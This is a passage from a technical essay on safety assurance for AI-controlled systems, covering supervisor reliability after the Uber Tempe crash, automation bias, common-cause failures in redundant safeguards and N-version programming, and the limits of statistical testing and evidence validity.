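The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. The operator spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Earlier that evening, she had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. Under full braking, the car needs about 21 metres to stop from 71 km/h, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. If she had again taken three seconds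 to respond, she would have needed an alert about four seconds before impact to stop in time. People may react faster in an obvious emergency, but 0.2 seconds is too short for anyone to respond.

About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, which allowed it to run more of them. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore had evidence that this safeguard was failing, but no good estimate of how often.

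NTSB also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The supervisor's PFD therefore depends on how often the AI fails. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that a model fails once in 1,000 uses and its supervisor misses one failure in ten, so one use in 10,000 results in an undetected failure. Developers then make the model ten times more reliable, but the supervisor, who now rarely sees a failure, misses half of them. One use in 20,000 now results in an undetected failure, so the risk has only halved. An analyst who kept the PFD at 0.1 would report a tenfold reduction in risk.

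### What experiments show about people who check AI

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it leads people to follow a system's wrong advice and overlook problems the system fails to flag.

One way to measure the second error is to record a person's judgement before and after they see the output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes counting the cases in which a wrong output overturns a correct first judgement. An assessor can use this count to calculate a PFD. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right in 90 of 100 cases that the AI gets wrong. If seeing the output overturns a fifth of those correct judgements, the reviewer catches only 72 errors, and the PFD rises from 0.1 to 0.28.

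The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Designers can act on the finding about effort by making a suggestion as easy to reject as to accept. The effect of time pressure is less clear, and *Stuck on Suggestions* suggests that it may depend on the task.

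Many experiments use people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. When experts did their real tasks and still showed the bias, the evidence for it was much weaker. The survey plausibly attributes much of the difference to incentives, but the studies also differed in task difficulty, and counting studies does not measure the size of the effect.

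Expertise doesn't remove the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Extra help for the reviewer may not solve it either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that was usually right, and concludes that it is hard to give them meaningful assistance.

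Supervisors do sometimes prevent accidents. In another of Uber's tests, an operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the test car's lane. The test car hit a parked car instead, presumably the lesser harm. Bridges and colleagues note that operators in process plants can also recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown.

### Article 14 and the question of blame

Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design these systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be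 able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

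These duties cover detecting, thinking and doing. But Article 14 sets no limit on the supervisor's failure probability or response time, and does not require drills. A company could therefore appoint a supervisor who has little chance of preventing an accident but will take the blame if one happens.

The Tempe crash gives this objection some support. Uber's operator had at least three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians and the system's limits. She had full authority to take over and a knob that disengaged the system, and company rules required her to watch the road and keep her hands close to the wheel. On paper, these measures meet much of what Article 14 requires. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, although it found that people are "very poor" at monitoring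 automation for failures. NTSB does not assign legal blame, but it still listed the operator's failure ahead of Uber's, even though she had the hardest task.

The usual reply is that oversight works if the supervisor's job is well designed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight a problem of organisational design first and of interfaces second. Uber's changes after the crash support this view. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's warning and emergency braking switched on, and stopped delaying its own emergency braking. It also lowered the top speed from 72 to 40 km/h and reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. Most of these changes made safety depend less on one person's attention, so they are stronger evidence for good design than for supervision.

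Both sides could accept a test of the supervisor's performance. Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, so a regulator could ask for evidence that supervisors catch planted errors under a normal workload, and hold the provider or the employer responsible if they don't. Without such evidence, an assessor has no reason to give the supervisor any credit for reducing risk. In the warehouse, the control room supervisor would get no credit for cases where a robot misses a person six seconds away. She might get credit for reducing the risk by a factor of 10 for a slower problem, such as a failing lamp in one aisle, if drills show that she notices it and removes the robots from that aisle in time.

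## What happens when safeguards fail together?

The first estimate of the warehouse robot's collision rate multiplied the AI component's miss rate by the scanner's probability of failure on demand (PFD). That is correct only if the scanner fails no more often after a miss than at other times. For three safeguards whose failures are A, B and C, the general formula is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

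Two failures, A and B, are independent if P(B given A) equals P(B). An analyst can take the figure for B from a separate test of B only if the failures are independent.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the model's misses occur in conditions that also stop the scanner from detecting a person. For example, a worker lying on the floor looks unlike the people in the training images and is below the scanner's beam. The scanner's PFD given a miss is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595 instead of 0.01. With one miss a year, and one person in ten failing to get out of the way, the robot causes 1 × 0.0595 × 0.1, or about 0.006 collisions a year. This is about one collision every 170 years, compared with one every 1,000 years in the first calculation.

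The last factor also depends on the worker's position, because a worker on the floor may be hurt or unconscious. If nobody in that position gets clear, the rate is 0.05 × 1 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.051 a year, or one collision in about 20 years.

Separate tests would hardly reveal the problem. The model misses one person in 1,000, so the shared condition accounts for one encounter in 20,000. If the model misses everyone who is lying down, these encounters raise the scanner's overall PFD only from 0.01 to about 0.01005. Both suppliers could report their figures honestly, and multiplying those figures would still understate the probability that both safeguards fail by a factor of six or more.

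Dependence between safeguards can also lower the risk. A laser scanner supplies its own light, so it may work well in the dark aisles where the camera does badly. If most of the camera's misses happened there, multiplying the two sensors' miss rates would overstate the risk that both fail together.

### One cause, two broken scanners

A common-cause failure occurs when several components or safeguards fail from one cause, such as a voltage surge or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. Engineers often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. They assume that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units at once, and that the rest occur separately.

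Take two identical scanners, either of which can stop the robot. As in the formula for a single scanner, λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. If a technician tests both on the same day, then approximately

PFD of the pair = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term covers separate faults present in both scanners at once, and the second covers shared faults. With one fault every 50 years and yearly tests, λT is 0.02 and a single scanner has a PFD of 0.01. If β is 0.1, the pair has a PFD of 0.00011 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. The second scanner therefore reduces the PFD ninefold. A third scanner would lower it only to about 0.001, because the shared faults remain.

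Even if β is zero, the pair's PFD is 0.00013 rather than 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The scanners are tested at the same time, so both are most likely to be broken just before the next test. Testing them six months apart lowers the PFD to about 0.00008 at no extra cost.

Common-cause failures are usually too rare for one company to count, so engineers tend to estimate β from a checklist of factors such as separate cabling, different designs and shared maintenance. The beta-factor model suits identical hardware, but it fits the camera model and the scanner less well because a trained model doesn't break down at some rate per year. For that pair, the analyst needs the scanner's PFD given that the camera model has missed, as in the robot calculation.

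### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software hardly wears out, and copies of one program fail on the same inputs. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several teams write a program from the same specification without communicating, all versions run at once, and a voting mechanism selects the majority result. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg.

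The expected benefit of multi-version programming depended on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), doubted that they would, because people tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. They also knew of an aircraft that had crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

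Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set of tests so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared every result with the output of a separate, heavily tested program.

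The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and independent failures would have produced about 126. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed. The overlap differed greatly from pair to pair, as a few examples from their data show:

| Versions | Failures of each | Expected together if independent | Observed together |
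|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 8 and 25 | 323 and 97 | 0.03 | 94 |
| 7 and 14 | 71 and 1,368 | 0.1 | 71 |

Version 8 failed on about one in 3,100 inputs overall, but on 94 of the 97 inputs that version 25 failed on. Each pair in the table has one program from Virginia and one from California, so the students had not copied from one another.

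In one case, the students' programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed on every input that made the second fail. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain it.

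Voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 17 times lower. If the failures had been independent, the individual rates imply that groups of three would have failed about once in 900,000 inputs, more than 600 times less often than single versions. An unlucky choice of versions could bring no improvement. Versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71 inputs where version 7 failed, so a majority of these three would have failed at least as often as version 7 alone.

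### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. This account relies on the reply to their criticisms, which quotes them at length but gives only one side. They objected that the students had worked without a rigorous development process, that the task was too small for programs to differ much, and that the testing was inadequate. In their own study, six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. They found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance and presented this as a contrary result.

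Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA study had counted faults, but independence is about failures. In their own programs, faults in apparently unrelated places had caused failures on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence, and noted that the group's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves less room for programs to differ. They also cited a later NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs and also found that the versions did not fail independently. Avizienis's former student Kelly had taken part in that experiment.

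This reply seems to establish that separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently, since one clear counterexample is enough. It leaves open how much a better process would help. Neither the critics nor Knight and Leveson had a controlled comparison. Knight and Leveson's programs were at most a thousand lines long, and most of their programmers had less than a year of professional experience. They limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

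Researchers also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group as failed whenever most of its versions failed. Joseph, another of Avizienis's students, wanted to count only cases in which the versions produced similar wrong results, since otherwise the voter would detect the disagreement. The right definition depends on whether the system has a fail-safe state. The Swedish signals turned red when the two programs disagreed, and the warehouse robot can stop. Joseph's definition is reasonable for such systems. If a system has to keep working, detecting a disagreement helps little unless the system can also identify which version is right.

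Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rates are extremely low. They find the subjective arguments for independence too weak to replace the missing data.

### Why separate work doesn't produce separate failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, had already given a mathematical explanation. Imagine all the versions that competent teams might write, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. In effect, θ(x) measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work without any contact, the chance that both their programs fail on that particular input is θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this gives

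P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the probability that the versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice, some inputs are nearly always harder than others, so versions drawn in this way fail together more often than the first term alone implies.

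For the robot, suppose that one encounter in 100 is hard, say because a shelf half hides the person. A randomly chosen camera model misses 10 per cent of these people and nobody else, so its overall miss rate is 0.001. Two such models both miss a person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of encounters, whereas an analyst who assumed independence would expect 0.000001. The second model therefore cuts the misses tenfold rather than a thousandfold. In the extreme case, every possible model misses the person in the same one encounter in 1,000 and in no others, so adding a second model does not reduce the misses at all.

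The way out is to make different inputs difficult for different versions. Littlewood and Miller explored this possibility in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), which extends the model to versions developed with different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties under methods A and B,

P(both fail) = mean of θ_A × mean of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

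Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If camera models have trouble with half-hidden people, while laser scanners have trouble only with people lying on the floor, the two may fail together less often than independent systems would. This is a reason to choose a second method that works well on the inputs where the first tends to fail. Using a different programming language or team may leave the same inputs difficult.

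Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, point out that both models predict the average behaviour of a randomly chosen pair of versions, but an assessor has to judge the particular pair in use. The Knight–Leveson table shows how much pairs can differ. Versions 6 and 22 failed almost independently, whereas version 8 failed on nearly all the inputs that caused version 25 to fail.

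### When one model checks another

AI developers often combine several models in an ensemble, or have a second model check the first. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, have little doubt that such diversity improves reliability, but find it very hard to say by how much. They think it probably makes a system considerably safer but adds less to the confidence an assessor can have in it. They argue from long experience with critical systems and offer no measurements on AI, though the old experiments fit their view well.

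Trained models can fail together for reasons that didn't apply to the programs Knight and Leveson's students wrote. Two companies may train person detectors on the same public images, hardly any of which show people crouching. Both models will then probably be bad at detecting crouching people, even if the companies work separately. Two products may also be adapted from the same base model and inherit its errors. And a checker may depend on the output of the model it checks. If a language model reviews refunds by reading the shop's AI assistant's summary of each complaint, it can't take into account a fact that the summary leaves out.

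Suppose the assistant decides one refund in 100 wrongly, and the reviewing model catches nine out of ten errors planted by testers. If it caught the assistant's real errors at the same rate, one refund in 1,000 would be wrong and undetected. But suppose half of the real errors come from an unclear clause in the returns policy that both models misread in the same way. The reviewer then misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, or 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 of the errors. That leaves 5.5 undetected errors in 1,000 refunds, so the reviewer catches 45% of the errors instead of 90%. The test accurately measured how often the reviewer catches planted errors, but those errors weren't representative of the ones the assistant makes.

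Developers can find out how often two models make the same errors by testing both on the same cases with known answers. If each model gets 200 of 2,000 cases wrong and their errors are independent, the expected number of shared errors is 200 × 200 / 2,000 = 20. If they share 110 instead, the second model is wrong on 55 per cent of the cases the first gets wrong, although it is wrong on only 10 per cent overall.

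It also matters whether the two models give the same wrong answer, because comparing their outputs detects only disagreement. Some matches occur by chance. On a question with one right and three wrong options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match in a third of the cases where both were wrong, so only a higher rate points to a common misconception. Shared errors alone don't show whether the cause is common training data or hard cases. The cause doesn't matter for the risk calculation, as Knight and Leveson observed of their programs, but it affects which remedy will work.

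Cost used to discourage people from building many versions of the same program. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap that people have started generating many versions from one specification. But because one model writes them all, rather than separate programmers, a misunderstanding of the specification may well appear in most versions. Generating them in different programming languages would not correct it. Using several language models and rewriting the specification might help more, but developers would have to run the versions on the same inputs to find out.

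### Finding and reducing dependence

Assessors can start by listing everything two safeguards share, including power supply, mounting, maintenance staff, software libraries, training data and the specification itself. Removing a shared item is usually more convincing than estimating its effect. For example, the ATLAS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider has a separate, redundant safety system that can put detector equipment into a safe state independently of routine control, as Sakharov (2026) explains in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*. A fault in the routine control software therefore need not disable the protection.

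Using sensors that work on different physical principles helps because they tend to have difficulty in different situations. A camera needs light and contrast, a laser scanner needs a surface that reflects its beam, and a pressure sensor needs contact. But two such sensors may still share a bracket, and a forklift that knocks the bracket out of line disables both.

Fault injection, which means triggering faults on purpose, can also reveal common causes if testers introduce one cause and observe every layer. They might lower the supply voltage, fill the aisle with steam, or lay a dummy on the floor. When the first layer succeeds, they also need to record what the later layers would have done. Otherwise, if the model detects the dummy and the robot stops, nobody learns that the scanner could not detect it.

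Joint tests work best on cases the first safeguard is known to fail. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, random trials would take far too long. The developers can instead collect images of people the model has missed, restage 200 of those scenes in the hall and count how often the scanner also fails. It should fail about twice if the two safeguards fail independently, and about 12 times with the 5 per cent overlap.

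Such results could supply the evidence of weak correlation that Poretschkin and colleagues call for. Their aim is right, but the requirement sets no threshold, and an ordinary correlation coefficient would be a poor way to meet it. In the robot example, the correlation between a miss by the model and a failure of the scanner is about 0.016. Almost anyone would call that weak, but it multiplies the collision rate by six. Even if the scanner failed on every miss, the coefficient would reach only about 0.31, because many of the scanner's failures occur when the model is right. Assessors should ask for the scanner's PFD given a miss by the model, rather than a correlation coefficient.

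### When another layer adds little

A new layer is worth little if it fails in the same conditions as the existing ones, however reliable it is otherwise. The table starts from the corrected rate of 0.006 collisions a year, with one person in ten failing to get clear:

| Change | Collisions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0060 |
| A scanner ten times as reliable, with the same beam height | 0.0051 |
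| A second, identical scanner (β = 0.1) | 0.0051 |
| An ultrasonic sensor near the floor that fails on one demand in ten | 0.0006 |

The first two improvements deal with random faults and leave the worker on the floor unprotected. The ultrasonic sensor is much less reliable than either scanner, but it covers the situation that causes most of the remaining risk. The developers would also have to check that it fails independently of the model and the scanner, as its figure assumes. Even if it does, the robot's risk would be about six times its target of 0.0001.

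Adding a layer can also do harm. A second scanner brings its own false stops, and staff who trust the extra protection may take less care. Developers may also use redundancy as a reason to test each part less. In the 1980s, some proponents of N-version programming argued that the individual versions could be less reliable because a vote among them would compensate, and Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the versions by mail order. That might have been a reasonable saving if the versions failed independently, but when they fail together, less testing leaves more faults that the vote can't correct.

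## What evidence shows that a safeguard works?

The most direct evidence that a safeguard works is a long run of tests in which it never fails. If its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the maker of the robot's laser scanner claims a PFD of at most 0.01. A scanner with exactly that PFD would pass n tests with probability 0.99ⁿ, and a worse one would pass less often. The testers choose n so that this probability is no more than 5 per cent:

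0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They need 299 tests without a failure. For small p the answer is close to 3/p, which is easy to remember.

| Claimed PFD | Failure-free tests for 95 per cent confidence | Time at two minutes a test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 1 hour |
| 0.01 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 12.5 working days |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 125 working days |

"95 per cent confidence" means that a scanner worse than claimed would pass such a test less than one time in 20. The probability that the claim is true may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what people knew about the scanner beforehand. A company that put 20 bad designs through the test could expect up to one to pass.

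The test can also reject good scanners. A scanner with a true PFD of 0.005, half the permitted figure, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 tests without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for the number of tests needed to limit both the chance of accepting a bad scanner and the chance of rejecting a good one. For a limit of 0.01, a true PFD of 0.005 and a 5 per cent chance of each error, the formula gives about 3,130 tests, with some failures allowed.

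### What the count takes for granted

The tests have to resemble the situations in which the safeguard will be needed. The scanner matters when the model has missed someone, and the people the model misses differ from those the robot ordinarily encounters. In the earlier example, workers lying on the floor make up one in 20,000 encounters but 5 per cent of the model's misses, and the scanner's beam passes over them. If testers copy ordinary traffic, 299 tests have about a 1.5 per cent chance of including anyone on the floor, so the scanner may well pass. If they copy the people the model misses, about 15 of the 299 dummies will be lying on the floor, and the scanner will miss every one of those.

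The tests must also be independent. If testers repeat each of ten scenes 30 times, and the result depends only on the scene, they have run ten tests, not 300. Ten clean results support a PFD of no better than 0.26. Hidden electrical faults cause a similar problem, because a scanner that works at nine o'clock will almost certainly still work at ten. A day of tests therefore shows a lot about what the scanner can detect but little about how often it breaks. To account for breakdowns, engineers need a failure rate and regular inspections.

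Finally, the system must stay the same. If the scanner fails test 250 and the developers correct its software, the 249 earlier successes belong to a different version, and the count starts again.

### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

Civil aircraft have to meet a much stricter requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

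Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. That probability corresponds to one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running a single copy of the system would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

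Butler and Finelli used data from an older experiment to extrapolate from the bugs developers had already removed. One program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

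Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure increased less than fourfold while testing increased nearly 12-fold. Fixing a bug can also introduce a new one, and only another long run without failures would show that it hasn't.

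This kind of extrapolation is even harder to justify for a trained model. As Wiesbrock notes, developers can't find the place in a neural network that produced a wrong answer and correct it. They retrain the model instead, which may change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle well.

Testing is more promising for safeguards that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for their extreme target. They set such systems aside because flight control software handles about ten inputs a second. But a shutdown mechanism that acts once a year is more like the slow system than like flight control software, and simulating 30,000 demands now takes little computing time.

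Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that faster computers had shifted the doubt to the simulation, specifically to the test equipment and the way testers decide whether a result is correct. If a simulator wrongly records a success on one demand in 1,000, no number of simulated demands can support a PFD of 0.0001. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can show, because the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

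### What other evidence can add

Design reviews, proofs and inspections give confidence that faults are rare, and people infer from this that failures will be rare too (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014, *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*). These methods don't measure a failure rate. For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178C lists 71 objectives of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest treating such work as evidence that a program may be perfect, meaning free of faults.

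Confidence that a safeguard has no fault can greatly strengthen the evidence from a modest number of tests. Suppose reviewers are 90 per cent sure that the small monitor program that checks the robot's stopping distance has no fault, and suppose a faulty version would have a PFD of 0.01. Before testing, the expected PFD is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. After 299 clean tests, Bayes' rule lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and the expected PFD to about 0.00005. It would take far more tests to support such a figure by testing alone.

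The result depends on the reviewers' figure of 90 per cent, which is a judgement, and on how often a fault would cause a failure. A fault that caused one failure in 1,000 demands would probably go undetected in 299 tests, so passing them would lower the probability of such a fault only from 10 to 7.6 per cent. The method hardly works for the camera model, because nobody believes that a trained model makes no mistakes.

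Operating experience avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it accumulates slowly. If 100 robots each miss one person a year, 299 real demands on their scanners will take about three years to accumulate. Someone must also notice and record each demand, including those where nothing happened because the worker jumped aside. Experience in one hall may not carry over to another. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could yet predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

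Testers can also switch the safeguard off and compare the results, to see whether it is what prevents the harm. Srivastava gives an invented example with 12 harmful outcomes in 40 failures without the safeguard and 1 in 80 with it. The raw rate falls 24-fold, but at the pessimistic ends of both confidence intervals, the safeguard removes only about 59 per cent of the harm.

The argument that connects this evidence to a number can also be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents often turn out to be mistaken, though not through dishonesty. Even a small chance of such a mistake can greatly raise the expected probability of failure on demand (PFD). If an argument for a PFD of 0.0001 has a 1 per cent chance of being badly wrong, and the true PFD would then be 0.1, the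 expected PFD is about 0.0011. More testing that relies on the same argument would barely lower that figure.

### The conditions that a claim covers

A PFD applies only within the system's operational design domain, the conditions the system is designed for. A list of those conditions shows the limits of the PFD claim, but a tester also needs to know how common each condition is.

Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. At the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs, accuracy is 90.7 per cent. Both testers worked correctly, but neither result describes the customer's situation.

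He proposes describing the domain as a probability model. For a warehouse, the analyst would list what can appear in a scene, such as people, loads and lighting, and divide each into classes. Each class gets a probability. The analyst then states which classes depend on each other, for instance that wet floors are more common near the loading door, and an algorithm completes the joint distribution. Testers draw scenes at random from this distribution. They can also use it to reweight old tests drawn from a different mixture of scenes, although this changes the statistical confidence of the result.

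The number of classes grows quickly. Four postures, three levels of light, five kinds of clothing and four kinds of floor make 240 combinations, so 299 tests would cover most of them only once at best. A clean result supports a claim about the average failure rate over the domain, but the scanner could still fail every time in one combination. In an example from Wiesbrock, a system misses people with light skin at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and people with dark skin at 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the groups are equally large, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and may satisfy the requirement, even though the rate for people with dark skin is 200 times the rate for people with light skin. Each group needs its own limit and full set of tests.

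The method depends on probabilities that somebody has to find or guess. Wiesbrock, who demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, accepts that a complete division into uniform classes is hardly possible but argues that a rough model is better than none. That seems right for frequent conditions. Random sampling yields too few cases of rare ones, such as the worker on the floor, so testers do better to stage them and reweight the results.

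### When evidence expires

Test results describe only the configuration tested. A new model, a reworded prompt or an additional tool can change what a language model application does. A supplier may also update a model without changing its name. In the warehouse, the operator may replace the lamps without considering this a change to the robot.

A change to one component can invalidate evidence about another. If the developers retrain the camera model, the new model may miss different people. The old scanner tests would then no longer represent the cases the scanner has to handle, even though the scanner itself is unchanged.

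Srivastava proposes rules for this in *R-BED*, a preprint dated November 2026. Each piece of evidence gets a record of the exact configuration, the test conditions, the owner, a review date and the components it depends on. When a component changes, the effect depends on how important that dependency is and how large the change is:

| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
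| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported returns to "unresolved", which never counts as safe. Permission to operate can't outlast the evidence it depends on, and the suggested maximum for the most serious and least controlled risks is 90 days. Srivastava also separates four levels of assurance for a control: installation, design review, measurement of its effect, and independent verification of that measurement. Where the possible harm is serious, a control earns credit only if its effect has been measured.

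In his refund example, the failure rate of a payment check may be at most 0.10. Testers force 25 refunds above the permitted amount, and none goes through. This is not enough, because the failure rate could still be as high as 0.137. After the developers add an independent check on the server, 60 failed attempts bring the upper bound down to 0.060 and the claim is supported. (He uses a slightly stricter interval than the formula above.)

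In the same example, a major change of model invalidates the evidence for the server's check, although the check is supposed to work whatever the model writes. Retesting may be sensible, since a new model could call the payment tool in ways nobody has tried, or it may be unnecessary. The table doesn't show which, because its result depends on what somebody declared to be a critical dependency. Another weakness is that a long series of small patches can alter a system considerably without triggering a retest. Srivastava leaves it to each organisation to set a cumulative limit.

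*R-BED* describes its defaults as illustrative and lists seven hypotheses for testing, including whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. Until someone tests them, it remains one author's careful checklist. Its underlying rule, that evidence should come with a statement of what would make it obsolete, is useful even without the rest of the checklist.

### What functional-safety standards ask for

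IEC 61508 sets a target for dangerous failures at each safety integrity level (SIL) and recommends development methods that become stricter at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still could not agree on what following its methods proves about a system's reliability.

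Trained models fit this scheme badly because its software methods assume a specification and code that people can review. The 2010 edition mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and advises against using it for this at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, partly addresses this problem. It distinguishes between AI that performs a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects people from equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers develop a safety function.

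The warehouse robot is an example of the conventional case. The scanner, relay and brake form the safety function, and engineers can assess them under IEC 61508 if they account for how often the model's behaviour will trigger them. If the camera model itself had to stop the robot, assessors would need further evidence about the model's data, robustness and behaviour outside the training conditions. TR 5469 acknowledges that, for some AI technology, no known set of methods would be enough.

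TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC planned TS 22440 as its successor, in three parts with requirements, guidance and examples. All three parts were still drafts in 2025. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) already covers AI components from safety requirements and training data to monitoring after release. It also calls for an argument that the evidence is sufficient.

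ISO 21448 (2022), another road vehicle standard, deals with harm that occurs even though nothing is broken. Developers look for foreseeable misuse and for situations in which the intended function is inadequate, such as when low sun dazzles a sensor. They try to reduce the known dangerous situations and discover unknown ones. The standard is meant for cases like the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian after its parts had worked as built. It does not apply to warehouse robots, but its approach would suit the case of the person who steps out from behind a shelf too late for any brake to prevent a collision.

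### A short safety case for the scanner

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It brings test results, design evidence and conditions of use together, so that a reader can see which conclusion depends on what. A complete one for the robot would cover every hazard. The part about the scanner might have this main claim:

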